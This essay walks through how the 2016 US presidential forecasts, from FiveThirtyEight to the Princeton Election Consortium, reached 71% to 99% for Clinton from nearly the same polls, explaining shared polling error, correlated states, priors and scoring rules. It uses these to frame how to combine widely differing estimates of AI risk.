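# What the spread among 2016 election forecasts teaches about combining AI risk estimates

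## The 2016 forecasts and the question they raise about AI

On 8 November 2016, the Republican Donald Trump beat the Democrat Hillary Clinton in the US presidential election. In the months before, several news organisations and academics had used opinion polls to publish a regularly updated probability that Clinton would win. Their final figures ranged from 71% to over 99%, as Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues record in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, the polling profession's own review. The forecasters used nearly the same polls, and most of the gap came from their different assumptions about how far the polls could all be wrong in the same direction.

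Estimates of the risk from advanced AI vary much more widely than the 2016 forecasts did, and nobody can yet check them against an outcome. The election is a smaller and better documented case of a similar problem, in which experts reach very different probabilities from shared evidence and leave the reader to decide what to do with them.

### What a forecast takes in and puts out

Americans choose a president through the Electoral College, which has 538 electors. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and Washington, D.C. has three. In 48 states and Washington, the candidate with the most votes there takes every elector, according to the US government's guide *Electoral College*, while Maine and Nebraska divide theirs. A candidate needs 270 electors to win and can get them while losing the national vote, as happened in 2000 and 2016.

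A forecaster therefore has to estimate some fifty separate contests and how they move together. Economists and political scientists had for decades used a simpler method, predicting the national vote from fundamentals such as economic growth, the sitting president's approval rating, and the number of terms one party has held the White House. Brookings' *What do the models say about who will win in November?* (2016) dates the newer, poll-based approach to 2004, when the biophysicist Sam Wang began combining state polls at what became the Princeton Election Consortium. Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight followed in 2008. The New York Times built its own model for its data section, The Upshot. The statistician Drew Linzer, who had launched the site Votamatic for the 2012 race, took his model to the political site Daily Kos in 2016.

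These models take in state polls, usually with national polls and sometimes with fundamentals, and output a probability. HuffPost's method is a fair example. For each state, the modellers drew a trend line through all the polls in their database and extended it to election day, then widened the margin of error to allow for undecided voters. In the state workings that HuffPost (2016) published, Clinton led New Hampshire by 3.3 points, with a 95% margin of error of ±2.1 points. Because 7.5% of voters there were undecided, the modellers added 2.5 points to the margin, making it 4.6. If the error follows a bell curve, that margin corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.35 points (4.6 divided by 1.96). Clinton's lead is then 1.4 standard deviations above a tie, which gives her about a 92% chance of winning the state. HuffPost's own figure was 92.2%.

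The last step combines the states by simulating the whole election 10 million times on a computer, as HuffPost (2016) explained a few days before the vote. In each run, the computer drew a number between 0 and 100 for every state and gave Clinton its electors if the number fell below her percentage chance there. The modellers correlated the draws, so that a bad result for Clinton in one state tended to come with bad results in others. Her probability of winning was the share of runs in which she won the Electoral College. The statisticians Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, call this kind of number a "synthetic frequency", meaning how often something happens inside a model. Nobody can rerun the real election to compare.

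### The final probabilities

| Forecaster | Final chance of a Trump win | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 1 in 3½ |
| Betting markets | about 18% | 1 in 5½ |
| New York Times Upshot | 15% | 1 in 7 |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 1 in 12 |
| HuffPost | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | under 1% | less than 1 in 100 |

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6% chance of winning, according to *Epic Fail?* in the statisticians' magazine Chance. An archived copy of the last forecast page from The New York Times (2016) gives him 15%, which its writers said was about the chance that a professional kicker misses a 37-yard field goal. (Crane and Martin report the newspaper's figure for Clinton as 91% in one place and 85% in another; the archived page has 85%.) In its final forecast, HuffPost (2016) gave Clinton a 98.2% chance and wrote that Trump had "essentially no path to an Electoral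 College victory."

The Daily Kos model produced two different forecasts a day apart. On the day before the vote, Linzer gave Clinton an 88% chance of winning and Trump around 12% in Votamatic's *Final 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016), and he repeated the 12% after the election. The election-day post from Daily Kos (2016) gave Clinton 92%, so the model's final figure for Trump was 8%.

The Princeton row needs a larger caveat. Two days before the vote, in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016), Wang wrote that his probability for Clinton had been 98–99% for some time, and that a more cautious assumption about polling error would lower it to about 95%. He declined to change the calculation so late. On election morning, in *Final Projections 2016* (2016), he gave Clinton 93% under the revised assumption, which leaves Trump 7%, but the headline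 number that people remember did not change.

The betting figure is a rough average. According to Business Insider (2016), Trump stood at 21% on the exchange Betfair on election morning and at about 12% on PredictWise, a composite of several markets. A Reuters report carried by NDTV (2016) put him at 22% on another market, PredictIt. Clinton's price there was 80%, so the two prices add up to 102% and neither is quite a probability.

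FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71% chance and Princeton gave her 99%, and both can pass for "probably Clinton". But FiveThirtyEight's chance for Trump was at least 28 times Princeton's, and that ratio would matter a good deal to somebody who had to prepare for a Trump presidency or insure against one. The forecasters disagreed little about the most likely result, but they differed in how sure they were of it. In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), Linzer found that every poll-based model's best guess had Clinton winning the same states, worth 323 electoral votes.

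### The result, and how the polls did

Trump won states worth 306 electors to Clinton's 232. The official tally in the National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results* is 304 to 227 because seven electors voted for someone other than their pledged candidate. Clinton won the national vote by 48.2% to 46.1%, a lead of almost 2.9 million votes. According to the *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017), Trump carried Michigan by 10,704 votes, Wisconsin by 22,748 and Pennsylvania by 44,292. These margins total 77,744 of the more than 13.8 million votes cast in the three states, and with their 46 electors Clinton would have won by 278 to 260.

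Many people concluded that the polls had failed. In 2017, a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, reported more mixed findings. National polls did well, putting Clinton 3.2 points ahead on average when she won by 2.1, and the typical national poll came closer than in most elections since 1936. State polls were much less accurate. Kennedy and colleagues examined 423 of them from the last two weeks and found that the average poll missed the margin between the candidates by 5.1 points, the largest error in the five elections they compared. Some of these errors were in opposite directions, but on average the state polls still overstated Clinton's margin by 3.0 points. In Wisconsin the average overstatement was 6.5 points, and every late poll had her ahead, by 2 to 12 points.

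The committee found good evidence for several causes. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the last week, and in Wisconsin they favored Trump by nearly 30 points. College graduates are more likely than other people to answer surveys, and in 2016 they leaned towards Clinton, but many state pollsters did not correct for having too many of them. Some Trump voters told pollsters only after the election that they had backed him. They may have been hiding their choice or may have decided late, and the committee's other tests found no evidence of "shy" Trump voters.

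Forecasters could not have predicted from any of this which way the polls would miss. Polls had understated the Democrat in 2000 and 2012, and Kennedy and colleagues compare the direction of the miss in any given year to a coin flip. They also stress that a poll is not a forecast, since pollsters measure opinion on the days when they ask, while forecasters predict a future event. That prediction needs assumptions that no poll contains.

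### The terms, with examples from the election

A *probability forecast* states how likely an event is, not whether it will happen. The Upshot's 15% for Trump is one. His victory did not refute it, and it did not refute Princeton's number outright either. The economist Justin Wolfers, who wrote for The Upshot, made this point to Solman (2016), in *How did the pollsters get Trump's win so wrong?*, using the newspaper's own comparison to a field goal. He said that a missed kick alone cannot show whether the kicker stood 37 yards out or right in front of the posts.

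A *prior* is what a model assumes before it sees the current data. Linzer's came from fundamentals, and in May 2016 it gave Clinton only a 35% chance of winning. Polls then raised her chance to 65% by July and as high as 96% in the autumn. Linzer noted afterwards that his fundamentals had predicted the national vote share very closely. But other people's fundamentals gave conflicting forecasts that year, so the accuracy of his doesn't show that he should have stuck with them. The political scientist Alan Abramowitz's model forecast a narrow Trump win, but he expected it to fail because it assumed two mainstream candidates and he didn't consider Trump one.

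*Sampling error* is the random error that comes from asking only some of the voters. It shrinks as pollsters ask more people, and averaging many polls shrinks it further. *Shared error* is an error that many polls make in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. Linzer found shared error when he looked for the source of his model's miss. He removed every poll from two firms that had supplied 29% of the state polls in his database, then ran the model again. The results hardly changed, because the remaining pollsters had missed in the same direction.

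Forecasters can build shared error into a model by linking the states, and the effect is large. The model in *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) gave Trump a low chance of winning in 2016 when each state's error was independent. When similar states erred together, his chance rose about fourfold. Because of a bug, an early version of the model linked states using the demographics of the wrong states, yet his chance rose by much the same amount, so having some link mattered more than exactly which states it joined.

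*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose form the modeller assumes is right. One example is Clinton's lead in New Hampshire, which was 3.3 points, give or take a few. Another is Wang's caveat, in which he kept his model but put in a larger number for the likely polling error, and Trump's chance rose from under 1% to 7%. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the form of the model itself. For example, when Daily Kos (2016) introduced its forecast, it said it was assuming that most kinds of polling error would "cancel out as random noise." That is a claim about how errors behave, and more polls of the same race could not have tested it before election night.

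Crane and Martin complain that forecasters routinely report how much their estimates vary but seldom report their doubts about the model. This is partly because doubts about a model's structure are hard to quantify. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) uses as a case study a 2020 election forecast that had to model how polling errors were correlated across the fifty states. There are 1,225 pairs of states, and past elections provide far too little data to estimate a correlation for each, so the modellers had to make strong assumptions, some of which were flawed. They noticed implausible ranges only after the forecast had gone live, and had to restart it and explain the changes in public.

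### From the election to AI

Election forecasters had several advantages over people who estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. They had a fixed date, two possible winners for practical purposes, well over a thousand state polls, and earlier elections from which to judge the size of polling errors. People who estimate AI risk have no polls or earlier cases, and they do not always mean the same thing by catastrophe. Their figures run from a fraction of a percent to tens of percent, a wider range, as a ratio, than the one between Princeton and FiveThirtyEight.

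A plain average of the five 2016 models gives Trump about an 11% chance of winning, which is higher than three of the five forecasts and less than half of FiveThirtyEight's. Whether that average is better than any single forecast depends on why the forecasts differed and whether they shared a mistake, which averaging would not remove. If experts with the same data could differ this much about an election, how should a reader combine estimates of AI risk that differ by a factor of a hundred?

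## How the same polls gave 71% and 99%

Sam Wang's Princeton model shows most easily how forecasters got such different probabilities from nearly the same polls, because its last step needs only Clinton's lead and the size of the error that all the polls might share. Wang and FiveThirtyEight roughly agreed on the lead, but their assumed errors differed by a factor of five or more.

### From polls to a probability

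Wang explained his procedure two days before the vote. For each of 56 contests (the fifty states, Washington, and the five congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska, which award their own electors), he took the median of the recent polls and its standard error, which measures how far off the median might be by chance alone. He used these to calculate the probability that Clinton was ahead in each contest. He then combined the 56 probabilities to get the exact chance of every possible electoral total, without simulating millions of elections as HuffPost did.

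Next he worked out how far every poll would have to move towards Trump, all by the same amount, to make the race a toss-up. He called this the Meta-Margin, and on 6 November it was 2.6 points. It expresses Clinton's lead in the Electoral College in points of the vote, so it can differ from her lead in national polls, which was 3.0 points.

The last step was to find the chance that the polls were wrong by more than 2.6 points in Clinton's favour. Wang assumed that the error followed a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This curve looks like the bell curve but has fatter tails, which make large misses more likely. The tails get fatter as the degrees of freedom decrease. In August, in Princeton Election Consortium's *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016), he told a reader that there had been too few past elections to determine the right number of degrees of freedom. He had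 chosen 3 to leave a small chance for an unforeseen event.

The curve also needs a scale, here written σ, for the typical size of the error. With 3 degrees of freedom the polls miss by less than σ about 61% of the time. Clinton's chance is then F(x), where x is her lead divided by σ and

F(x) = ½ + (1/π) × [ (x/√3) / (1 + x²/3) + arctan(x/√3) ].

If σ is 1.1 points, then x is 2.6 / 1.1 = 2.36, the two terms in the brackets are 0.477 and 0.938, and their sum divided by π is 0.450. Adding a half gives 0.950, or 95%, the figure Wang published as his more cautious alternative. The table repeats the calculation with the same lead and other values of σ.

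| Assumed shared error (points of the lead) | Clinton's chance | Trump's chance, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 1 in 145 |
| 0.8 | 97.6% | 1 in 42 |
| 1.1 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 86% | 1 in 7 |
| 4 | 72% | 1 in 3½ |
| 5 | 68% | 1 in 3 |

Only the assumed error changes from row to row, yet the table covers nearly the whole range of published forecasts. The 2-point row is close to the Upshot's 85% and the 4-point row is close to FiveThirtyEight's 71%. After the election, Wang wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium's site that all the poll averagers had very similar margins, but that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty had corresponded to about 4 points and his own to less than one. The 4-point figure is Wang's summary of FiveThirtyEight's model, which had dozens of parameters and no single setting for this error.

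It is less clear which number Wang used. His post of 6 November gives both 0.8 and 0.5 in the same place, apparently because he corrected one to the other. Readers who commented on the post quoted 0.8, so 0.5 is probably the later entry, and it also reproduces his published 99%. But on election night he wrote in *Looking ahead* (Wang, 2016) that he had misjudged the shared error "by a factor of five", which fits the ratio of 4 to 0.8 better than the ratio of 4 to 0.5. Both 0.5 and 0.8 are under one point.

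The fat tails affected the confident forecast much more than the cautious one. With a bell curve and σ = 4, Clinton's chance would have been 74%, about the same as in the table. With σ = 0.5, a bell curve would have given Trump a chance of about 1 in 10 million. Wang's choice of curve was therefore much more careful than the obvious alternative, but his forecast was still too confident because the scale was so small.

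Part of the gap may have come from the lead itself. The Simply Statistics blog post *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) compared FiveThirtyEight's adjusted polls with the raw ones and found that the adjustments favoured Trump by about 1.5 points on average. Linzer disagreed with this kind of explanation. He thought FiveThirtyEight simply trusted the polls less, rather than reading them in a more pro-Trump way. As a rough estimate from the formula, Clinton would still have had a 94% chance if Wang had cut his estimate of her lead by the full 1.5 points, to 1.1, and kept σ at 0.5.

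All of these probabilities assume that the direction of the polling error is unknown. Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) calculated what happens if the polls all lean the same way by a known amount, using an imaginary state, much like Michigan, where Clinton led by 3.5 points. One model gave her a 70% chance there and the other gave her 99%. (The figures match bell curves with standard deviations of about 6.7 and 1.5 points.) If every poll overstated her lead by 2 points, her chances fell to 59% and 84%. If the overstatement was 4 points, the magazine's estimate for Michigan, they fell to 47% and 37%. The confident model ended up lower than the cautious one because a half-point deficit makes a loss more likely when the expected errors are smaller.

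### Why more polls do not help

Linzer's database held nearly 1,400 state polls. Together, that many polls would give an accurate answer if their errors were independent.

Suppose there are n polls, each with an error of variance s² (the square of its typical size), and suppose that the errors of any two polls have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum has n terms of s², one for each poll, and n(n−1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

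variance of the average = s² × ( r + (1 − r)/n ).

When r is zero, this is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as polls accumulate. When r is above zero, only the second part shrinks. The first part, r × s², is the shared error, and it stays the same however many polls there are.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehra, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls with election results. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical poll missed a candidate's share of the vote by 3.5 points, about twice the error implied by pollsters' published margins. Those margins should contain the result 95% of the time, but they did so for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

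The researchers then split each race's errors into a part shared by all its polls and a part that varied from poll to poll. The shared part averaged about 2 points across the races. To check that the method did not create this result, they ran it on simulated polls that had only sampling error and found a shared error of about 0.2 points. The error in the real polls was about the same a month before the vote as a week before it, so voters changing their minds late cannot account for most of it.

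Separate polling firms may go wrong together for several reasons. They have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, and they make similar corrections for those who refuse to answer. They also use similar questions to decide who is likely to vote, so an unexpected turnout throws off all their estimates. Across all the elections, though, the errors were centred on zero, so there was no lasting lean towards either party for a forecaster to subtract.

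A typical error of 3.5 points with a shared part of 2 points gives a correlation of about one third, since 2² / 3.5² is about 0.33.

| Number of polls averaged | Typical error of the average if errors are independent | Typical error if the correlation is one third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 2.0 |

After the first ten polls, another ninety add almost no accuracy. However many polls a forecaster averages at this correlation, the result is never more accurate than the average of three independent polls would be.

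The shared part of the error also can't be seen until the votes are counted. The spread among the polls depends only on s² × (1 − r), the part that differs from poll to poll. If every poll overestimates Clinton by 3 points, the polls can still agree perfectly. Close agreement therefore shows that their separate errors are small, but not whether the polls are right.

The same algebra applies outside polling. If the errors of a hundred experts on AI risk had a correlation of one third, their estimates would also be worth about three independent ones, and their agreement would be just as weak a sign that they were right. Shirani-Mehra and colleagues could estimate the shared error in polling from 608 known election results, but there are no known outcomes from which to estimate the shared error in experts' estimates of AI risk.

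The polling figures are easy to misread because they use different units. Shirani-Mehra and colleagues measured errors in one candidate's share of the vote. If a poll gives Clinton 2 points too many, it gives Trump 2 too few, and it overstates her lead by 4. The 2-point shared error they found is therefore an error of about 4 points on the scale of Wang's Meta-Margin, which seems to confirm FiveThirtyEight's figure exactly.

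But that average includes races for senator and governor, where polls do worse. For presidential races alone, the typical error was 2.5 points and the shared part was 1.2, or 2.4 points on the lead. With that error, Wang's formula gives Clinton about an 82% chance. The right figure could be lower than 2.4, since some of each state's shared error is local and would cancel out across the country, or higher, since many more voters than usual were undecided in 2016. The record of past polls did not support 99%, and on its own it did not clearly support 71% either.

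### States that go wrong together

A candidate who is behind usually needs several upsets at once, and the chance of that depends heavily on whether the upsets have a common cause. On election day, Daily Kos made the confident case for Clinton by going through the states Trump needed. He had to win Florida, where Clinton had an 88% chance, North Carolina, where she had 75%, and Nevada, where the site thought he had probably already lost. He also needed one more state from a group where Clinton had a 99% chance and led by at least 4 points, such as Colorado, Michigan, New Hampshire or Pennsylvania. The site argued that only an industry-wide polling error like that of 1948, when pollsters wrongly expected Thomas Dewey to beat Harry Truman, could stop her.

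The same overstatement of Clinton's support could let Trump win several of these groups of states at once. A 4-point lead was supposed to make the last group safe for Clinton, but the polls' average error across the states was larger than that. By Votamatic's count, Trump's margin was 5 points better on average than the polling averages had indicated.

The statistician Arnold Barnett, writing in Chance, quantified the link for three states that Democrats had counted on. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the three results were independent, his chance of winning all of them would be the product, 0.8%, or 1 in 125.

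Barnett then estimated the link from history. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for the same candidate in 10 of the 12 elections before 2016, so he put the chance that they would do so again at 10/12. Trump's chances in the two states add up to 39.5%, but that sum double-counts the case where he wins both. Subtracting the 2/12 (16.7%) chance that he wins only one leaves 22.8%, which is twice the chance that he wins both, so that chance is 11.4%. Treating the two states as independent gives 3.8%.

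Michigan had nearly always voted the same way as the other two, so Barnett assumed it would follow them whenever they agreed. That makes the chance of Trump winning all three about 1 in 9, roughly fourteen times the 1 in 125 he would have if the states were independent. Starting from the other pairs of states gave similar answers. The method is crude because states can vote alike for decades through shared loyalties, which is not quite the same as their polls being wrong together. But the chance of winning all three could not exceed 16.5%, Trump's chance in Wisconsin alone, and Barnett's estimate is much closer to that limit than to 1 in 125.

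Linking the states can also hurt the underdog. If the three were independent, Trump's chance of winning at least one would have been 49%. With Barnett's link it falls to about a third, because his wins tend to come together. A link raises the chance of winning every state in a group but lowers the chance of winning at least one. Trump's path required winning Florida, North Carolina and all the other close states, plus at least one of these three, so a forecaster had to go through the whole map to tell whether the link raised or lowered his overall chance.

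Nate Silver told the economist Steve Levitt on a Freakonomics podcast, some years after the election, that his model gave Trump a higher chance mainly because it linked the states' results. Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania have similar white working-class voters, so Clinton could lose her small leads in all three at once, though people thought this very unlikely. Silver said a model that ignores this link gives a very overconfident answer, and he named HuffPost and Princeton as examples.

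This isn't quite right for those two models. HuffPost's model did correlate the states, and Wang's last step moved every state by the same amount, the strongest link possible. Replying to the criticism in comments under Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, Wang agreed that his first step treated the states as independent and that he had missed regional patterns, such as one across the industrial Midwest. But he blamed his failure on a 4% error across all the polls, made worse by his very low estimate of how large such an error could be. The bug described earlier favours his explanation, because the model linked the wrong states and still got much the same answer.

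A second model shows that linking the states' polling errors is not enough if those errors are assumed to be too small. Kremp, who worked on the forecast with the statistician Andrew Gelman (pakremp, 2016), gave the errors in different states a high correlation of 0.7. But he assumed a standard deviation of only about 1 point of vote share in a close state, so the polls there would be within 2 points either way 95% of the time. In Wisconsin, the average late poll overstated Clinton's lead by 6.5 points, or more than 3 points of vote share.

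Late in the race, Gelman and Kremp updated their forecast with early-voting figures and made a further mistake. Gelman admitted in *Election forecasting updating error* that they had correlated the polling errors across states but not the errors in the early-voting estimates. Estimating a state's result from its early votes requires an assumption about the people who have not voted yet, and if that assumption is wrong, it is likely to be wrong in many states. Because Gelman and Kremp treated these errors as independent, the errors cancelled out in the forecast, as in the left-hand column of the table of averaged polls, and their probability for Clinton came out close to 100%.

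Gelman added that they had known both the polls and the early-vote figures could be flawed, but that the agreement between the two gave them "a false feeling of near-certainty". A second kind of evidence helps only to the extent that it can be wrong independently of the first.

### What the modellers assumed before they saw a poll

Forecasters also differed over whether to use anything besides polls. Linzer's prior came from fundamentals and gave Clinton a 35% chance in May. Kremp's version of Linzer's model started from a similar formula, which predicted she would win 48.6% of the two-party vote. HuffPost's modellers used only polls.

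Linzer's and Kremp's models started with Trump ahead but ended up giving Clinton a very high chance of winning because a model weighs its prior against the polls according to the precision assigned to each. In the simplest version, each weight is one divided by the variance. Kremp's prior for a single state was loose. For Virginia, it was centered on 48.6%, with a 95% range from 38% to 59%, which is a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. He assumed the polls were accurate to about 1 point.

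The weights are then 1/5.6², or 0.03, for the prior and 1 for the polls, so the prior counts for about 3% of the result. If polls put Clinton at 52%, the combined estimate is 51.9%. If he had assumed the polls were good only to 3 points, the prior would have counted for 22% and the estimate would have been 51.2%. The real model also tracked changes over time and across states, so these figures only illustrate the principle. Assuming too small a polling error makes the margin around the estimate too narrow and also gives almost no weight to the prior, which could have moved the estimate away from the polls.

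Natalie Jackson, who built HuffPost's model, made a similar point about her competitors in a HuffPost article soon after the vote. She wrote that some of them had included economic and other information, but that it had little effect and all the media forecasts relied mostly on polls. Months earlier, several political scientists who used such information without polls had predicted a Trump win or a very close race.

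A prior can also make a forecast more confident. In August, Wang's calculation from the polls alone gave Clinton a 92% chance, and his version with a prior, which he had deliberately kept weak, gave her 95%.

### The defence of the confident forecasts

Wang had evidence for his small number. In his post of 6 November, he wrote that the final Meta-Margin had missed by an average of only 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections. The winner had also tended to do a little better than the Meta-Margin indicated, so the errors had rarely hurt the front-runner. He found no precedent for a 5-point error against the leader across all the state polls.

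This was a reasonable argument. If the true scale of the error had been 4 points, a miss of less than 1.2 points would have happened in only about one election in five, and an average miss of 0.6 over six elections would have been very unlikely. Wang also thought that FiveThirtyEight's many parameters, each with its own uncertainty, together added more uncertainty than the polls justified and so biased its forecasts against whichever candidate was ahead.

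But six elections is a small sample for judging how large polling errors can get in a bad year, and all six came from a period when polls had done well. Wang had faced the same choice of period in August. Between 1952 and 2012 the lead in national polls typically moved by about 6 points during a campaign, but since 1996 it had moved by only about 3. He decided that 2016 resembled the recent, calmer elections and used the smaller figure. Clinton led by 5.5 points at the time, and this change alone raised her chance of winning from 78% to 92%.

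Wang himself raised the best objection in an update to that August post. Undecided and third-party voters made up 20.5% of the electorate, compared with 9.5% at the same point in 2012. In earlier years with a strong third candidate, the lead had moved by 4 to 14 points.

Silver chose a longer period. He said in Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017) that the 2016 race was about as volatile as the average since 1972, and that people had wrongly treated the unusually stable 2012 race as normal. He also pointed to the undecided voters. Clinton had about 46% and Trump about 43% in the final national averages, and Silver thought that nobody polling in the mid-40s was safe. Obama had a similar lead over Romney in 2012, but with 49% or 50%, which left fewer voters to win over.

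The two men disagreed about which past elections were comparable, and collecting more polls in 2016 could not have settled it. Starting the record in 1972 gives a larger polling error than starting it in the 1990s, and either choice can be defended before the election.

Another of Wang's assumptions is harder to defend. He wrote that the day-to-day movement of the Meta-Margin automatically revealed the error shared among the states, since independent errors would cancel in the total. The movement does reveal swings that affect many states, but an error that stays the same all year doesn't move the Meta-Margin. Shirani-Mehra and colleagues note in the polls' favour that a constant shared error cancels when one compares this week's polls with last week's, so polls are better at tracking a trend than at measuring a level. For the same reason, a steady trend cannot show that the level is right.

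His other doubtful assumption was that the error would shrink as the election approached. He told a reader of the Princeton Election Consortium that the shared error in his model had been 3 points months before the vote, and that he had set it to decrease over time, which was why Clinton's probability rose. This makes sense for the risk that voters change their minds, because they have no time left to do so on the last day. But the risk that pollsters are reaching the wrong people is as great on the last day as on any other. His model used one number for both risks, so it reduced both.

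Wang's final projections put his Meta-Margin at 2.2 points for Clinton on election morning. Trump then won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by 0.7 points each and Michigan by 0.2, according to Cook Political Report's *56 interesting facts about 2016 election* (2016). Clinton needed all three, so a shift of about 0.7 points toward her would have made the result a toss-up. The Meta-Margin's error was therefore about 2.9 points. This is nearly five times the average of the previous six elections, but it is less than the 4 points that Wang attributed to FiveThirtyEight, so it would not have seemed unusual to a forecaster who used that figure.

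Wang had also argued that the exact number did not matter much for his purpose, which was to help activists decide where to spend their time. Whether Clinton's chance was 91% or 99%, he thought the presidential race was "basically settled" and activists should work on close races for Congress. This made sense only if the true figure was in that range, because at 72% the presidency would have been one of the closer contests on the ballot.

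### What the forecasters said afterwards

Jackson wrote that her greatest bias had been trusting polls too much. She knew from her own research that they contained more error than most people realise, but she kept looking at how consistent they were. The exact margins varied, but the polls always had Clinton winning the states she needed. The formula for averages rules out inferring from this consistency that the polls were accurate. Jackson had spent the last week of the campaign publicly attacking Silver for calling forecasts above 90% unreasonable. She still thought he had been unfair, but she conceded that he was "absolutely correct" about the possibility of polling errors that all went the same way.

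She also wrote that the structure of her model was not the problem and that its data were wrong. But the model was also at fault. Forecasters know the data might be wrong, and they set how likely that is when they choose the size of the shared error. FiveThirtyEight's model used much the same wrong data and gave Trump more than ten times the chance that hers did.

Linzer took a middle position. He argued that no reasonable model based on the polls could have predicted a Trump victory, because nothing in them suggested one. He has a good case if "predicted" means making Trump the favourite. Clinton led the polling averages by 5 points in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and by 7 in Michigan, and allowing for a larger error of unknown direction only moves her probability of winning closer to 50%. Linzer accepted that he should have been less sure, because as many as 12% of voters were still uncommitted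 on the eve of the election and most forecasters, himself included, had not allowed enough for the chance that these voters would mostly choose the same candidate.

Wang took the blame most plainly. He wrote in December that he had made the mistake in July, when he set the size of the shared error, which "seemed like a minor parameter". He concluded that forecasters should publish the lead with a margin, such as 2 points plus or minus 2, because a probability hides how close the race is. Quanta Magazine proposed keeping the probabilities only if forecasters also published how much each one would change under a shared error of 2 or 4 points. The first table in this section would have provided this information for Wang's forecast.

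In a later post, *The New Gilded Age, By The Numbers*, Wang said that he would raise the shared error to 2 points for the 2020 election. He said this setting would have given Clinton a 68% chance in 2016, which "seems about right". The arithmetic works only if these are points of vote share, equal to about 4 points of the lead, which is the value he had attributed to FiveThirtyEight. He chose the new setting knowing the 2016 result, which his forecast had got wrong.

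## What a track record can say about whom to trust

The 2016 result counts against Wang's forecast and in favour of FiveThirtyEight's. Statisticians can calculate by how much, and they have several methods for using such calculations to give forecasters with better records more weight in an average. But these methods need known outcomes, and presidential elections provide few, while AI forecasting has only recently begun to provide any.

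### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 0.29 chance and he won, so its score was (1 − 0.29)², or 0.50. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For FiveThirtyEight that is −ln 0.29, or 1.24. Lower is better here too, but the score has no upper limit.

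| Forecaster | Chance given to Trump | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| New York Times Upshot | 15% | 0.72 | 1.90 |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| HuffPost | 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q but reports p should expect a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. The same is true of the logarithmic score. Moving a forecast towards 50% to look careful, or away from it to look bold, makes the expected score worse.

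The Brier and logarithmic scores treat near-certain forecasts differently. Someone who gave Trump one chance in a thousand would have a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than Princeton's 0.98. Their logarithmic score would be 6.91, compared with Princeton's 4.61, and a forecaster who had said zero would have an infinite score. This matters a lot for rare disasters, because the Brier score barely distinguishes 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 even after the disaster has happened.

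The coin flip scores better than all five forecasters in the table because Trump won, and it would have scored worse than all five if Clinton had won. Scores are informative only as averages over many events, because a single election can't test either of the two things that a good average Brier score requires. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists these in its prompt to language models as calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

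### The evidence from one election

One election can still change how much to trust one forecaster over another. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the probabilities that their models gave to what happened. The new odds that one model is right rather than the other are the old odds multiplied by this factor. If the old odds were even, the new odds equal the Bayes factor.

Shortly after the election, Novak's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, a post on the blog of the clothing company Stitch Fix, used this ratio to compare FiveThirtyEight with Princeton. It took their probabilities for Trump as 18% and 1%, which gives odds of 18 to 1 in FiveThirtyEight's favour. But FiveThirtyEight's final probability was 29%, which would make the odds 29 to 1. If Princeton's 1% is also replaced with the 7% that Wang gave Trump on election morning under his revised assumption, the odds fall to about 4 to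 1. The ratio is therefore quite sensitive to which of Princeton's two numbers is used.

Novak's second estimate used the number of states each model got wrong. Both missed the same five: Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Five misses was the most likely number under FiveThirtyEight's probabilities and at the high end of what was plausible under Princeton's. This gave odds of a little better than 3 to 1 in favor of FiveThirtyEight. Novak thought the true odds were between 3 to 1 and 18 to 1, probably nearer to 18 to 1.

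If Clinton had won, the Bayes factor would have favoured Princeton by only 99 to 71, or about 1.4 to 1. Princeton would have needed about ten such wins by the favourite to make up for one Trump victory. A very confident forecaster gains a little from each expected result and loses far more on an upset, so a long run of good results is weak evidence that extreme confidence is justified.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

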